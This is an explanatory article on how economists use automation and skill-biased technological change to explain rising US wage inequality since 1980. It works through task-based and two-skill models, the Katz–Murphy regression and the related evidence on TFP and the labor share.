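# Automation and skill-biased technological change as explanations of the shift in US wages since 1980

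## What happened to US wages, and the two technological explanations

Automation and skill-biased technological change are two explanations for why pay gaps in the United States have widened since about 1980. The wages of Americans with university degrees rose much faster than those of other workers, and some groups with little schooling came to earn less, after inflation, than similar workers had in 1980. In the automation explanation, machines and software took over tasks that these workers used to do. In the skill-biased explanation, new technology made skilled workers more productive and so raised employers' demand for them. Other explanations involve institutions, such as the minimum wage and trade unions.

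Both technological explanations imply a growing pay gap between graduates and other workers, so the gap alone cannot show which is right. Economists have had to look at finer features of the wage structure, the pattern of relative pay across groups of workers and across the wage distribution.

### Pay by education, sex and position

Before 1980, wage growth was broad. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) divides American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were born in the US. Real wages (adjusted for inflation) grew by about 50 percent between 1950 and 1980, and the groups that later fared worst shared in that growth.

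The pattern broke after 1980, when the real hourly wages of people with a postgraduate degree climbed while those of people with little education stagnated or fell. These trends come from a series by the economist David Autor, reproduced by Acemoglu and Restrepo, that tracks wages from 1963 for men and women at five levels of education. Men without a high-school degree did worst, with real earnings about 15 percent below their 1980 level by the second half of the 2010s. Some of that fall may reflect a change in the makeup of the group, since fewer Americans now leave school without a degree and those who do may differ from the dropouts of 1980.

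Economists usually summarize these movements with the college premium, the gap in average pay between college graduates and high-school graduates. They normally measure it in log points. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural log of pay, which is close to 1 percent for small changes and somewhat more for large ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, the pay of workers with a college degree but no higher degree rose 25 log points, or about 28 percent, relative to that of high-school graduates. For workers with a postgraduate degree, the relative rise was 42 log points, or about 52 percent. Most of the rise in the premium came early, and Valletta examines the later flattening in *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* (2016). In the 2020s, pay gaps narrowed at the bottom of the pay distribution.

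Averages for the whole workforce hide much of this. Average real wages rose 29 percent between 1980 and 2016, but about two thirds of that increase came from a more educated workforce. With education held constant, the rise was about 10 percent. Real wages fell in 121 of the 500 groups, and those 121 groups made up 53 percent of the 1980 population.

From 1979 to 2018, women's median real wage rose 25.7 percent while men's fell 5.1 percent, according to the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point's *Real Wage Growth (or Lack Thereof)* (2020), which draws on Congressional Research Service figures. The male median fell even though the typical man had more schooling in 2018 than in 1979. At the 90th percentile, the wage that only a tenth of workers exceed, real pay rose in every demographic category. The Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2018* (2019) links that growth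 to the rising premium for education beyond high school, because college-educated workers are more common among high earners. It adds that the jobs people hold also matter, and may explain why education alone did not raise wages for some groups.

Inequality can also be measured by comparing wage percentiles, regardless of who the workers are. The 90/50 ratio divides the wage at the 90th percentile by the median wage to measure the spread of the upper half. The 50/10 ratio does the same for the lower half. In *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, Danieli (2026) finds that the upper ratio rose steadily, while the lower ratio fell in the 1990s, as low-paid workers gained on the middle, and rose again after 2000. From the late 1980s until around 2000, the median lost ground to both high and low wages, a pattern economists call wage polarization. The changes in the lower half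 are hard to explain if technology simply favors more skill over less.

### Gaps between groups and within them

The college premium and the percentile ratios do not measure the same kind of inequality. Between-group inequality is the difference in average pay between demographic groups: graduates and non-graduates, men and women, older and younger workers. Within-group inequality is the spread of pay among people who share those characteristics, such as two 40-year-old male high-school graduates of whom one earns twice as much as the other. The variance of log wages splits exactly into the two parts:

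total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance inside the groups

with each group weighted by its size. The fall in dropout men's earnings, the college premium and the narrowing of the gap between men and women all belong to the first term. The 90/50 and 50/10 ratios mix both terms, since a worker at the 10th percentile may be there because of a lack of schooling or because of low pay relative to others with the same schooling.

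The standard model of skill-biased change does not explain the second term. In that model there are two kinds of labor, skilled and unskilled, and each worker supplies some number of efficiency units (a measure of how much effective labor a person delivers in an hour). A worker's wage is the market price of a unit multiplied by the number of units supplied. If technology halves the price of unskilled labor, the wages of the two high-school graduates in the earlier example both halve, and the ratio between them stays at two. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) conclude more generally that within-group inequality does not respond to skill prices at all, and that in this model any change in overall inequality must closely follow the skill premium. Explaining a wider spread of wages among people with the same education requires a further assumption, for example that they differ in skills that the survey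 does not record.

The make-up of the workforce complicates both kinds of measure. Hoffmann, Lee and Lemieux (2020), in *Growing Income Inequality in the United States and Other Advanced Economies*, trace the growth of US income inequality largely to education, through both a growing gap between education groups and a composition effect from the larger share of highly educated workers. If incomes vary more among graduates than among other people, a larger share of graduates can increase inequality even when pay at each level of education stays the same.

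### Automation and skill-biased technological change

Automation is technology that lets capital (machines, robots, software) perform tasks that workers used to perform. A standard example is the numerically controlled machine tool, which uses a program to move the cutting tool. Guiding that tool by hand was once the machinist's central task in shaping a metal part. Another example is office software that took over clerical work. A group's task displacement is the share of its tasks, weighted by their importance, that it loses directly to automation. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, white American men aged 26 to 35 without a high-school degree lost about a quarter of their tasks to automation between 1980 and 2016, while some groups lost almost none. Firms don't always dismiss workers whose tasks are automated; they may move them to other jobs or just hire fewer people.

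Skill-biased technological change, or SBTC, is technical progress that raises the relative demand for skilled workers. In the standard model, it does so by making them more productive at what they already do. Design software, for example, lets an engineer test a bridge on a screen and complete more designs in a week, but the engineer still does the designing. Economists usually simplify further by assuming a factor-augmenting technology, one that makes a kind of worker uniformly more productive in every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that no real technology does this for all or even most of a worker's tasks. Satellite navigation, for instance, improves a driver's route-finding but not the rest of the job.

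Capital-skill complementarity, an idea closely related to SBTC, means that equipment is more useful in combination with skilled workers than with unskilled ones. When equipment gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, which raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones even if the skilled workers haven't become better at anything.

A single product can count as both automation and skill-biased technological change. Design software that speeds up an engineer may also do the work of the drafter who used to prepare the drawings. Because the two definitions classify effects on particular workers, counting computers or software purchases does not by itself show which effect is being measured.

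Whether higher productivity raises a group's relative pay depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the relative use of two inputs responds to their relative price. For example, more productive engineers make designs cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, buyers and firms shift toward engineering-intensive products and methods enough to raise demand for engineers, and engineers' relative wage rises. If it is below one, the shift is too small to offset the need for fewer engineers per design, and their relative wage falls. The best-known US estimate for skilled and unskilled labor, by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy in 1992, is about 1.4, according to *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). At that value, a 10 percent rise in the number of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones lowers their relative wage by about 7 percent if technology doesn't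 change.

Two economy-wide quantities also come up constantly in this debate, the labor share and total factor productivity (TFP). The labor share is the part of value added that goes to workers. A factory that adds $100 to the value of its materials and spends $60 of it on pay has a labor share of 60 percent. Automation moves part of production from labor to capital, so economists look for signs of it in industries where the labor share has fallen. But the share may also have fallen because firms raised prices further above costs, or because workers lost rents, meaning pay above what they could earn in their next best job. TFP growth is the growth in output that growth in labor and capital does not account for, and it is a rough measure of technical progress. US TFP rose about 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, and a technological theory of wages has to be consistent with that figure as well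 as with the wage data.

Workers displaced by automation look for other work and compete with the people already doing it, which pushes down wages there too. Economists call these ripple effects. Technology and changing demand also counteract this by creating new tasks, which are activities that use labor and did not exist before. Programming jobs, for example, did not exist in the early twentieth century.

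### Routine work and the middle of the pay scale

The definition of automation, the first explanation, covers skilled work too, although people often describe it as the automation of low-skilled work. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out in *Unpacking Skill Bias* that the machines of the industrial revolution took over spinning, weaving and knitting from skilled artisans, and that artificial intelligence may take over tasks that skilled workers do today.

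Routine work was easy to automate after 1980 because it follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Some routine tasks are manual, such as repeating the same weld on an assembly line, and others are clerical, such as filing or bookkeeping. Cleaning a hotel room takes little formal education, but it isn't routine because the mess is different every time, and a robot of the 1990s could not do it. Under Acemoglu and Autor's classification, about a third of occupations in 1980 were routine.

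Many of these jobs paid fairly well. When Acemoglu and Restrepo rank their 500 groups by hourly wage in 1980, task displacement over the following decades is highest in the middle of the ranking. It is also much higher for workers without a college degree than for those with one. Both findings can hold because in 1980 a man who had left school early could still earn a middling wage in a car plant. "Low-skilled" is therefore a roughly accurate description of the most affected workers only if it means "without a degree" rather than "lowest-paid."

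The term "middle" can mislead, because the ranking uses group averages and individual wages vary widely around them. Danieli notes that routine workers are spread almost evenly across the bottom half of the wage distribution. If automation lowered all routine wages by the same proportion, we would expect wages to fall across that whole half, not particularly in the middle. Danieli proposes instead that technology replaced the skill in routine jobs but not the worker. For example, when the register does the arithmetic, a cashier who is good at arithmetic loses a pay advantage over one who is not. This is a third kind of technological change, distinct from those that make skill more valuable or simply remove the worker.

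### What "accounts for" can mean

Studies in this field tend to report their main result as the percentage of a change in wages that automation, computers or the decline of unions accounts for. These percentages have different denominators, so they often aren't directly comparable.

Some are shares of variance across groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo's headline result, that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of changes in the wage structure from 1980 to 2016, is of this sort. Let *y* be the change in a group's log wage, *x* its task displacement and *β* the coefficient on *x* in a regression. The share is then

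*β* × Cov(*y*, *x*) / Var(*y*)

The share of variation explained by task displacement is large when the groups that lost the most tasks are quite consistently the groups whose wages did worst. The formula does not test whether displacement caused the wage changes. The share also leaves out any effect common to all groups, because the regression's constant absorbs it. Automation could therefore have raised or lowered average wages, and the share could still be 60 percent. The share also depends on which other variables are in the regression. It is 67 percent when displacement is the only variable and 55 percent when the regression also includes sex, education, manufacturing employment and the growth of different industries.

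Other percentages are shares of the rise in the college premium, which is a single gap between the average wages of college and high-school graduates. In a simulation of the whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation raised the college premium by 21 percent, which is 80 percent of the observed increase. In the same simulation, automation accounts for 55 percent of the rise in the postgraduate premium and about 50 percent of the changes in the wage structure across all 500 groups. The share for all groups can be lower than the share for the college premium because automation can explain most of the widening gap between college and high-school graduates and still leave much unexplained about wage changes between old and young workers, or between men and women with the same degree.

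The remaining common usage refers to a percentile gap such as the 90/10 or the 50/10. A typical study constructs a hypothetical wage distribution, such as the one that would have existed if union membership had stayed at its 1979 level, and measures how much less the gap widens in it than it actually did. The widening to be explained reflects changes in inequality within groups, which a comparison of group averages leaves out. An explanation that accounts for much of the change in wage differences between education groups may therefore account for little of the change in the 50/10 gap.

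Danieli reports that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 percent of the wage trends in question, and that 78 percent of the rise in the skewness of log wages came from a growing correlation between how well an occupation pays and how unequal pay is within it. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it rises when the top half spreads out while the bottom half draws together. Neither number is a share of the college premium or of the variance between groups. Shares from separate studies need not add up to 100 percent. Studies can attribute the same decline in wages to each of two forces that affected the same people at the same time, such as robots and falling union membership in the car industry. If a third force pushed wages the other way, the shares of the first two can exceed 100 percent without any error in the arithmetic.

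## What the two theories predict, and where they can be told apart

The standard model of skill-biased technological change builds on an idea that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen proposed in 1974. In his account, new technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers while schools and universities keep raising the supply, and the college premium grows whenever demand grows faster than supply. Katz and Murphy later turned this idea into an equation they could fit to US data. The automation explanation rests on a newer model, in which technology changes which workers or machines do each task. Both models can produce a rising college premium. Their predictions differ for the real wages of less educated workers, the labor share and TFP, and economists have tried to use these differences to test the models.

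### The two-skill model

Firms in the standard model hire H hours of skilled labor and L hours of unskilled labor. In US applications these are usually the hours of college graduates and high-school graduates, with people who attended college but did not finish split between the two. Two more numbers, AH and AL, represent technology. If AH doubles, every skilled hour does what two hours did before, in every activity. Output is

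Y = [(AH·H)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labor. Competitive employers hire until the wage equals the output that one more hour adds, so the skilled wage is the derivative of Y with respect to H:

wH = Y^(1/σ) × AH^((σ−1)/σ) × H^(−1/σ)

The unskilled wage has the same form, with AL and L in place of AH and H. Dividing one wage by the other removes Y, and taking logs gives the model's wage equation:

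ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

The left side represents the college premium. The term −(1/σ) ln(H/L) is the effect of supply, which lowers the premium as graduates become more plentiful.

The term ((σ−1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) is the effect of technology, which combines two opposing effects on the relative wage. If skilled workers become 10 percent more productive, each hour of their work yields 10 percent more, but the larger supply of what they make lowers its relative price by 10/σ percent. With σ at 1.5, the price falls by 6.7 percent and the relative wage rises by 3.3 percent. The relative wage does not rise if σ is one or less, so the skill-biased explanation needs σ above one. Even at 1.5, relative pay rises by only a third of the productivity gain, so a large rise in the premium requires a very large rise in productivity.

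Economists do not observe AH/AL directly, so they estimate σ, remove the effect of supply from the observed premium, and attribute the rest to technology. Katz and Murphy assume that AH/AL grows steadily, and the equation then tracks the US premium fairly well, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in *Unpacking Skill Bias*. But this remainder includes anything that raised the demand for graduates relative to other workers, including automation, so a good fit is not evidence for one technological explanation over the other.

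The SBTC model has more trouble explaining real wages. AH, the productivity of skilled workers, affects the unskilled wage only through total output Y. When AH rises, Y rises, and so does the unskilled wage, whatever the value of σ. This is because the two kinds of labor need each other's output. When engineers finish more designs, for example, construction crews have more to build. With σ above one, standard SBTC cannot lower anyone's real wage. (If σ were far below one, the skilled workers' own real wage could fall, because the price of their work would drop by more than their output rose.) The model can produce a falling unskilled wage only if unskilled workers became relatively more numerous, which is the opposite of what happened in the United States, or if their productivity, AL, fell.

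In *Online Appendix for "Unpacking Skill Bias"*, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if AL never fell, the growth of AH/AL that Katz and Murphy estimated should have raised unskilled wages by at least 1.95 percent a year from 1963 to 1987. Later estimates by Acemoglu and Autor (2011) imply growth of at least 0.98 percent a year from 1992 to 2008. But the real wages of men without college peaked in 1970 and then fell by about 0.2 percent a year, while those of women without college rose by about 0.2 percent a year. The prediction fails for both sexes, though a weaker minimum wage or weaker unions could also have held wages below what technology alone would have produced.

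### From tasks to wages

The automation model starts one level further down, with the tasks that go into a product. To make and sell a shirt, people or machines have to design it, spin the yarn, weave or knit the cloth, dye it, advertise it and transport it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. λ is probably low, since extra weaving is a poor replacement for missing transport.

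Each group of workers has its own productivity at task x, equal to A × ψ(x), where A applies to everything the group does and ψ(x) is specific to that task. The pattern of ψ across tasks is the group's comparative advantage. Capital also has a ψ, which is zero for any task that no machine can yet do.

Firms give each task to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes 10 invoices in that time, at $2 each. An accountant who earns $60 an hour could process 20, but at $3 each, so the clerk keeps the task despite being slower. If software can then process an invoice for $1.50, the firm buys it, and the clerk could get the task back only by accepting less than $15 an hour.

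A group's task share, written Γ, adds up all the tasks it performs, weighted by their importance. The wage follows from setting the demand for the group's labor equal to its supply. Demand for a task is proportional to total output y and falls with the task's price, raised to the power λ. The price of a task equals the wage divided by the worker's productivity. Adding the hours that all the group's tasks require, setting the sum equal to the hours ℓ that the group supplies, and solving for the wage gives

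w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) × A^((λ−1)/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

Apart from the last factor, this is the wage formula of the two-skill model. In that model the division of work between groups never appears, so Γ is in effect a constant. Here it changes whenever a task changes hands. With the number of workers fixed, a change in technology moves the group's wage by

d ln w = (1/λ) d ln y + ((λ−1)/λ) d ln A − (1/λ) × task displacement

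The term (1/λ) d ln y is the productivity effect. New technology makes the economy richer, which raises demand for every task and every group's wage by the same proportion, so this term cancels out of any comparison between groups. The term in A covers improvements to the work the group already does, including tools that help with only some of it. Its sign depends on whether λ is above or below one, for the same reason as in the two-skill model. Task displacement enters with a minus sign whatever the value of λ, because workers who lose a task must spread their hours over their remaining tasks, which lowers the price of those tasks.

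The equation is exact only if no two groups of workers can do the same task. Acemoglu and Restrepo start with this assumption to exclude ripple effects, then drop it later. Once groups can compete for tasks, σ rather than λ measures how easily employers substitute one group for another. The elasticity σ is at least as large as λ because a group that becomes cheaper also takes over tasks at the margin from its competitors.

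*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats λ below one as the realistic case, whereas the skill-biased explanation needs σ above one. Both can be true because σ, unlike λ, also reflects tasks moving between groups. If graduates became better only at the tasks they already had, their relative wage would fall with λ below one, and most of the benefit would go to other workers. If they became better at all tasks, they would also take over tasks from other groups, which could raise σ above one. On this view, even standard SBTC raises the college premium partly by moving tasks from one group to another.

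New tasks have the opposite effect of automation. They increase Γ for the group that performs them, which raises its relative wage. If mostly graduates perform them, new tasks widen the college premium without displacing other workers.

### How automation can lower real wages

A displaced group's real wage falls when its task displacement is larger than the growth of output, d ln y. The invoice example shows why this can easily happen. The clerk loses the whole task, worth $2 an invoice, while the economy gains only the 50-cent difference in cost. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace labor but saves little money. Such a technology displaces as many workers as one that saves a lot, but raises demand for their remaining work much less.

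In the task model, automation always raises the average wage, in proportion to its contribution to total factor productivity (TFP). Firms adopt a machine only if it lowers costs. In a competitive market, lower costs must raise the pay of some factor of production, and the return to capital cannot rise because the supply of capital is perfectly elastic. The gain therefore goes to labor as a whole, though not necessarily to every group of workers. This result depends on competitive markets, constant returns to scale and the elastic supply of capital. If workers earn rents, for instance, automating well-paid jobs can lower the average wage.

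A standard production function can only represent a robot as more productive capital, which in that framework raises every group's wage. Better equipment for tasks machines already do, such as faster inventory software, has the same effect. This is one reason Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish automation from capital-skill complementarity, which, like SBTC, does not easily explain falling wages at the bottom.

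A model with only two skill groups cannot describe losses in the middle of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) use three groups and arrange tasks from simple to complex. When machines take over tasks in the middle, medium-skill wages fall relative to those of both other groups. Some medium-skill workers move into simpler tasks and others into more complex ones. Whether high-skill wages rise relative to low-skill wages depends on which way most of them move. The decline of production and clerical jobs fits this pattern better than it fits a general move toward higher skill. The skill-biased model could also include a third group, but it would then need a separate explanation for why productivity in the middle had lagged.

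### Predictions side by side

The table compares four kinds of technological change. The last, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call skill upgrading, occurs when new technology lets skilled workers take over a task from unskilled ones. For example, managers with word processors type their own letters instead of handing them to a typist.

| Technological change | Pay of skilled relative to less skilled workers | Real wage of less skilled workers | Labor share | TFP gain that comes with it |
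|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers become more productive at everything (standard SBTC) | Rises if σ is above 1 | Rises | Little or no change | Large |
| Capital improves at tasks it already does | Little direct effect | Rises | Falls if λ is above 1, rises if below | Large |
| Capital takes over tasks of less skilled workers (automation) | Rises | Rises or falls | Falls | Can be small |
| Skilled workers take over tasks of less skilled workers (skill upgrading) | Rises | Rises or falls | No change | Can be small |

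Unlike automation, standard SBTC does not move tasks from labor to capital, so the labor share does not change as long as capital is in elastic supply. The textbook two-skill model has no capital, so its labor share is always 100 percent.

The entries for TFP come from two formulas. If all skilled workers become 1 percent more productive, TFP rises by 1 percent times their share of GDP. If automation displaces less skilled workers, TFP rises by

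share of less skilled workers in GDP × task displacement × π

where π is the average proportional cost saving on the automated tasks. When π is close to zero, the displacement is still there but the gain in TFP almost disappears.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the college premium rises by 25 log points, about as much as it did between 1980 and 2016, while the number of workers of each kind stays fixed. Let σ be 1.5, and let skilled workers receive 30 percent of GDP, less skilled workers 35 percent and capital 35 percent. The results below are first-order approximations, which treat large changes as if they were small, so only their rough sizes matter.

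In the standard model of skill-biased technological change, relative pay rises by one third of any gain in skilled workers' productivity. A 25 log point rise in relative pay therefore requires their productivity to rise by 75 log points, which more than doubles it. Because skilled labor's share of GDP is 30 percent, this adds about 22 log points to total factor productivity.

Under automation, relative pay changes by 1/σ times the displacement, so less skilled workers have to lose 37.5 log points of their tasks to produce the same pay gap. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a cost saving of 30 percent, based on industrial robots. With that saving, TFP rises by 0.35 × 37.5 × 0.30, or about 4 log points, which is less than a fifth of the rise under skill-biased technological change.

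Acemoglu and Restrepo show in their appendix that TFP growth equals the sum of each group's wage growth weighted by its share of GDP. By this rule, real wages under SBTC rise by about 23 log points for less skilled workers and 48 for skilled workers. Under automation, they fall by about 5 log points for less skilled workers and rise by about 20 for skilled workers.

These results depend on the assumptions. If automation saved more than about 57 percent of the cost of each task, less skilled workers would gain from it too. If the elasticity σ were 2 instead of 1.5, SBTC would need only 15 log points of TFP growth, and automation about 5. The closer σ is to one, the more TFP growth SBTC needs and the less plausible it seems. Much of the dispute about productivity therefore depends on the value of σ, which economists have to estimate from time series.

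### Setting the predictions against US data

The 22 points of TFP growth that SBTC requires in the example are less than the roughly 30 log points that the United States recorded from 1980 to 2016, but they would leave little growth for all other technical progress to explain. The example also holds the supply of graduates fixed, but the actual supply grew fast and pushed the premium down. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the relative demand for college workers rose by 3.3 percent a year between 1963 and 1992. Technology had to account for all of that rise, because only 1.3 points appeared as a higher premium and the other 2 offset the growing supply.

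Katz and Murphy's estimates imply that AH/AL grew by 11.3 percent a year from 1963 to 1987. Skilled workers received about 17 percent of GDP at the start of that period, so this growth alone implies TFP growth of at least 1.9 percent a year, against a recorded 1.2 percent. The gap is smaller with Acemoglu and Autor's higher estimate of σ, 1.63, which implies at least 1.2 percent a year for 1963 to 1992, against a recorded 1.1 percent. But that minimum rises to about 1.8 percent if the calculation uses the average skilled share over the period instead of the share at the start. For 1992 to 2008, the minimum is 1.5 percent, against a recorded 1.0 percent. In most versions of the calculation, then, standard SBTC implies more technical progress than the United States had, even if nothing else contributed to TFP growth.

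Automation passes this test without difficulty. To produce the whole shift in demand by itself, it would have had to add as little as 0.54 percent a year to TFP from 1963 to 1987 and 0.34 percent from 1992 to 2008. It would also have lowered unskilled wages, by 0.12 percent a year from 1963 to 1992 and by 0.5 percent a year from 1992 to 2008. (These wage figures leave out a division by the labor share that the accounting rule calls for. Including it would make the declines larger.)

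The labor share is the harder test for the automation theory. In the example, less skilled workers, who earn 35 percent of GDP, lose 37.5 log points of their tasks. If spending on each task stays constant, about 13 percent of GDP moves from labor to capital, and the labor share drops from 65 percent to 52 percent. If automation alone widened the college premium, the labor share would fall sharply unless new tasks made up much of the loss.

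In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare displacement with changes in demand for college workers across 44 US industries. They adjust each industry's labor share for changes in wages and capital costs, then count the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as the effect of new tasks. From 1987 to 2016, displacement reduced the labor share by an average of 16 percent, and new tasks raised it by 10 percent. An additional 10 percent of displacement went with an 8 percent larger rise in relative demand for college workers, and displacement explained about 30 percent of the variation in that rise across industries.

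Over the whole economy, though, displacement on this measure accounts for at most 0.44 percentage points of an annual demand shift of roughly 2.4 points, or less than a fifth. The measure probably misses some automation, because it treats each industry as either automating or creating new tasks in any five-year window, but not both. If an industry does both, the two partly cancel in the data. The measure also counts only changes within industries. Still, this share is far below the one that the same economists later attributed to automation when they compared 500 groups of workers, so the estimate depends heavily on how displacement is measured.

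### Limits of the contrast

The predictions in the table apply to SBTC in its standard form, where AH rises and AL does not fall. A more general version lets AL fall, which removes most of the contrast. Suppose that, in the example, AH rises by about 46 log points and AL falls by about 29. The difference is 75, so the college premium rises by 25 log points as before. TFP rises by 0.30 × 46 minus 0.35 × 29, which is again about 4. Because the premium and TFP match the automation case, the accounting rule implies that real wages do too, with the less skilled losing 5 log points and the skilled gaining 20. Even perfect data on wages, employment and TFP could not distinguish the two economies. Only the labor share would differ, since it falls under automation but not when AL falls.

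Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that general SBTC would capture some displacement effects, but they object that it doesn't explain why technical progress should make some workers less productive. A machinist does not become worse at guiding a cutting tool when the factory buys a machine that guides itself. They offer the task model as the explanation and treat a falling AL as shorthand for lost tasks. This is a sensible argument that the task model is the better economic description, but it doesn't test the two theories against each other. An economist who prefers the older notation can accept every wage result in the task literature and still call it skill bias.

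Skill upgrading causes a similar problem, because it too can lower the real wages of less skilled workers with little gain in TFP, yet it involves no machine that replaces labor as a whole. Falling wages at the bottom are therefore evidence against standard SBTC but don't establish automation. The labor share is again the only one of the four quantities that distinguishes skill upgrading from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on it when they argue that skill upgrading cannot be the full explanation, since the US labor share fell, at least in manufacturing. Their argument depends heavily on one statistic, which higher markups or lost worker rents can also lower. The table also has no row for technology that leaves the worker in place and replaces only the skill in the job.

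Even with a perfect measure of the labor share, the two explanations would overlap, because a single product can replace some workers and make others more productive, as design software does with drafters and engineers. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane built their 2003 model of computers around this double effect. In their model, cheaper computers replace people in routine work and make skilled workers more productive at nonroutine problem-solving and communication, while unskilled workers keep the nonroutine manual work. In the task model's wage equation, the same computer purchase appears as displacement for the bookkeeper and as a higher A for the manager who reads the accounts.

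## Evidence from national time series: the supply of graduates and the price of equipment

The earliest attempts to measure skill-biased technological change used two annual national series, the college premium and the number of college graduates relative to other workers. Economists fitted the two-skill wage equation to these series and attributed to technology any changes in the premium that supply could not explain. Later work tried to explain those changes with a measured variable, the growing stock of business equipment.

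### Katz and Murphy's regression

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used 25 annual rounds of the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. They sorted about 1.4 million workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years since leaving education. They measured wages only for full-time employees with a steady attachment to work, so that the mix of people in each average would change little over time. They measured supply by the hours of everyone who had worked at all during the year, including the self-employed.

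They then combined the 320 groups into two kinds of labor, "college equivalents" and "high school equivalents." They counted a person with some college as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69 of a high school graduate, because the wages of people with some college moved with the wages of those two groups in roughly those proportions.

The premium went up and down over the period. College graduates gained about 9 log points on high-school graduates from 1963 to 1971, lost 11.5 by 1979, and gained 11.7 by 1987. Relative supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year on average, but it grew faster than that in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly before and after. The regression puts numbers on this pattern:

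log college premium = constant + 0.033 × year − 0.709 × ln(college supply / high-school supply)

The coefficient on supply is −1/σ, so the elasticity of substitution σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41. The coefficient on the year implies that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if relative supply had not changed. Dividing that trend by (σ−1)/σ gives the 11.3 percent annual growth in the relative productivity of skilled workers that made the standard model hard to reconcile with TFP.

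From 1982 to 1992, the trend adds 33 log points to the premium. Relative supply grew by about 1.9 percent a year, or 19 log points over the decade, which subtracts 0.709 × 19, or 13.5. The equation therefore predicts a rise of 19.5 log points. If supply had kept growing at its earlier rate of 4.4 percent a year, it would have subtracted 31 points, and the premium would have risen by less than 2. In this account, the premium rose because the relative supply of graduates grew more slowly, while technology moved no faster in the 1980s than before.

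Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used this idea to explain the history of the American wage structure in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*. Goldin and Katz (2012) write in *Long run changes in US wage structure* that skill-biased technological change has raised the relative demand for educated workers for at least a century. Wage gaps still narrowed for most of the twentieth century because the supply of skills grew even faster. Autor, Goldin and Katz extended this analysis again in 2020, with data going back to the early 1900s.

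### How much the regression can identify

Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 annual observations that are not independent. The standard error on the supply coefficient is 0.150, and a range of two standard errors either way puts σ between about 1.0 and 2.4. If σ were 1.0, a rise in skilled workers' productivity would not raise their relative pay. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each year's premium is close to the previous year's.

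The estimate of σ also depends heavily on the assumption that demand grew at a constant rate. The data contain only the premium and relative supply, and Katz and Murphy show that for every value of σ, some path of demand fits them perfectly. If σ is between 0.5 and 1, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily, but if it is 1.41 or above, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1980s. The regression yields a single value because it assumes constant growth. It also assumes that fluctuations in supply had causes other than the premium, although young people may well choose college because it pays.

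Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, a summary of a review by David Autor, notes that the race framework generally assumes technical advance rather than measuring it directly. The 0.033 time trend would also include the effect of a steady weakening of unions, for example.

Katz and Murphy also looked for evidence of what caused the trend. The growth of industries and occupations that employ many graduates accounted for about a third of the implied rise in demand. Trade also raised demand for graduates in the 1980s, but its effect was small compared with the growth in supply. Most of the rise in demand occurred within detailed sectors, which they interpreted as a likely sign of skill-biased technological change. But automation produces the same pattern. When a car plant replaces welders with robots, graduates become a larger share of its workforce,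 even if no one moves to another industry and its engineers become no more productive.

### The forecast after 1987

If supply grows by 1.9 percent a year, the Katz and Murphy equation predicts that the premium will rise by almost 20 log points every decade. The premium actually rose by about 23 log points over the two decades from 1980 to 2000. Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, extend the equation's predictions to 2017 and find that the error keeps growing.

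The usual fix is to let the trend change over time. With a break in 1992, Bowlus and colleagues get a σ of 1.55 for 1963 to 2008, close to the original figure, and the trend drops from 2.9 log points a year to 1.9. Replacing the break with a smooth curve gives a σ of 1.79. Both versions fit well, but they imply that growth in demand for graduates slowed just as computers and the internet were spreading through American offices. Acemoglu and Autor found this hard to reconcile with common intuitions about the technology of the 1990s.

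Another possibility is that growth in demand for graduates really did slow. The method doesn't require demand to rise at a constant rate, and computers might have favored graduates less in the 1990s than in the 1980s. But economists chose the date of the break after seeing where the forecast failed. A model that gets a new trend whenever the old one misses can fit any path of the premium, so a good fit is weak evidence about technology.

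Results from the later years alone are worse. In data from 1988 to 2008, the coefficient on supply is positive, as if extra graduates raised the relative pay of graduates, which no σ allowed by the theory can produce. Bowlus and colleagues find that the standard method gives a sensible sign only when the sample includes enough years before 1980 to cover both sides of the slowdown in supply. The estimate of σ therefore depends largely on one event, the end of the boom in college graduates, and adding more recent years does not supply another event of that size.

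### Young graduates and old ones

The original model treats all college graduates as interchangeable once their hours have been weighted by pay, but wages in the 1980s do not fit that assumption. Katz and Murphy found that, among workers with one to five years of experience, college graduates earned 1.44 times as much as high-school graduates in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. The ratio changed much less among older workers.

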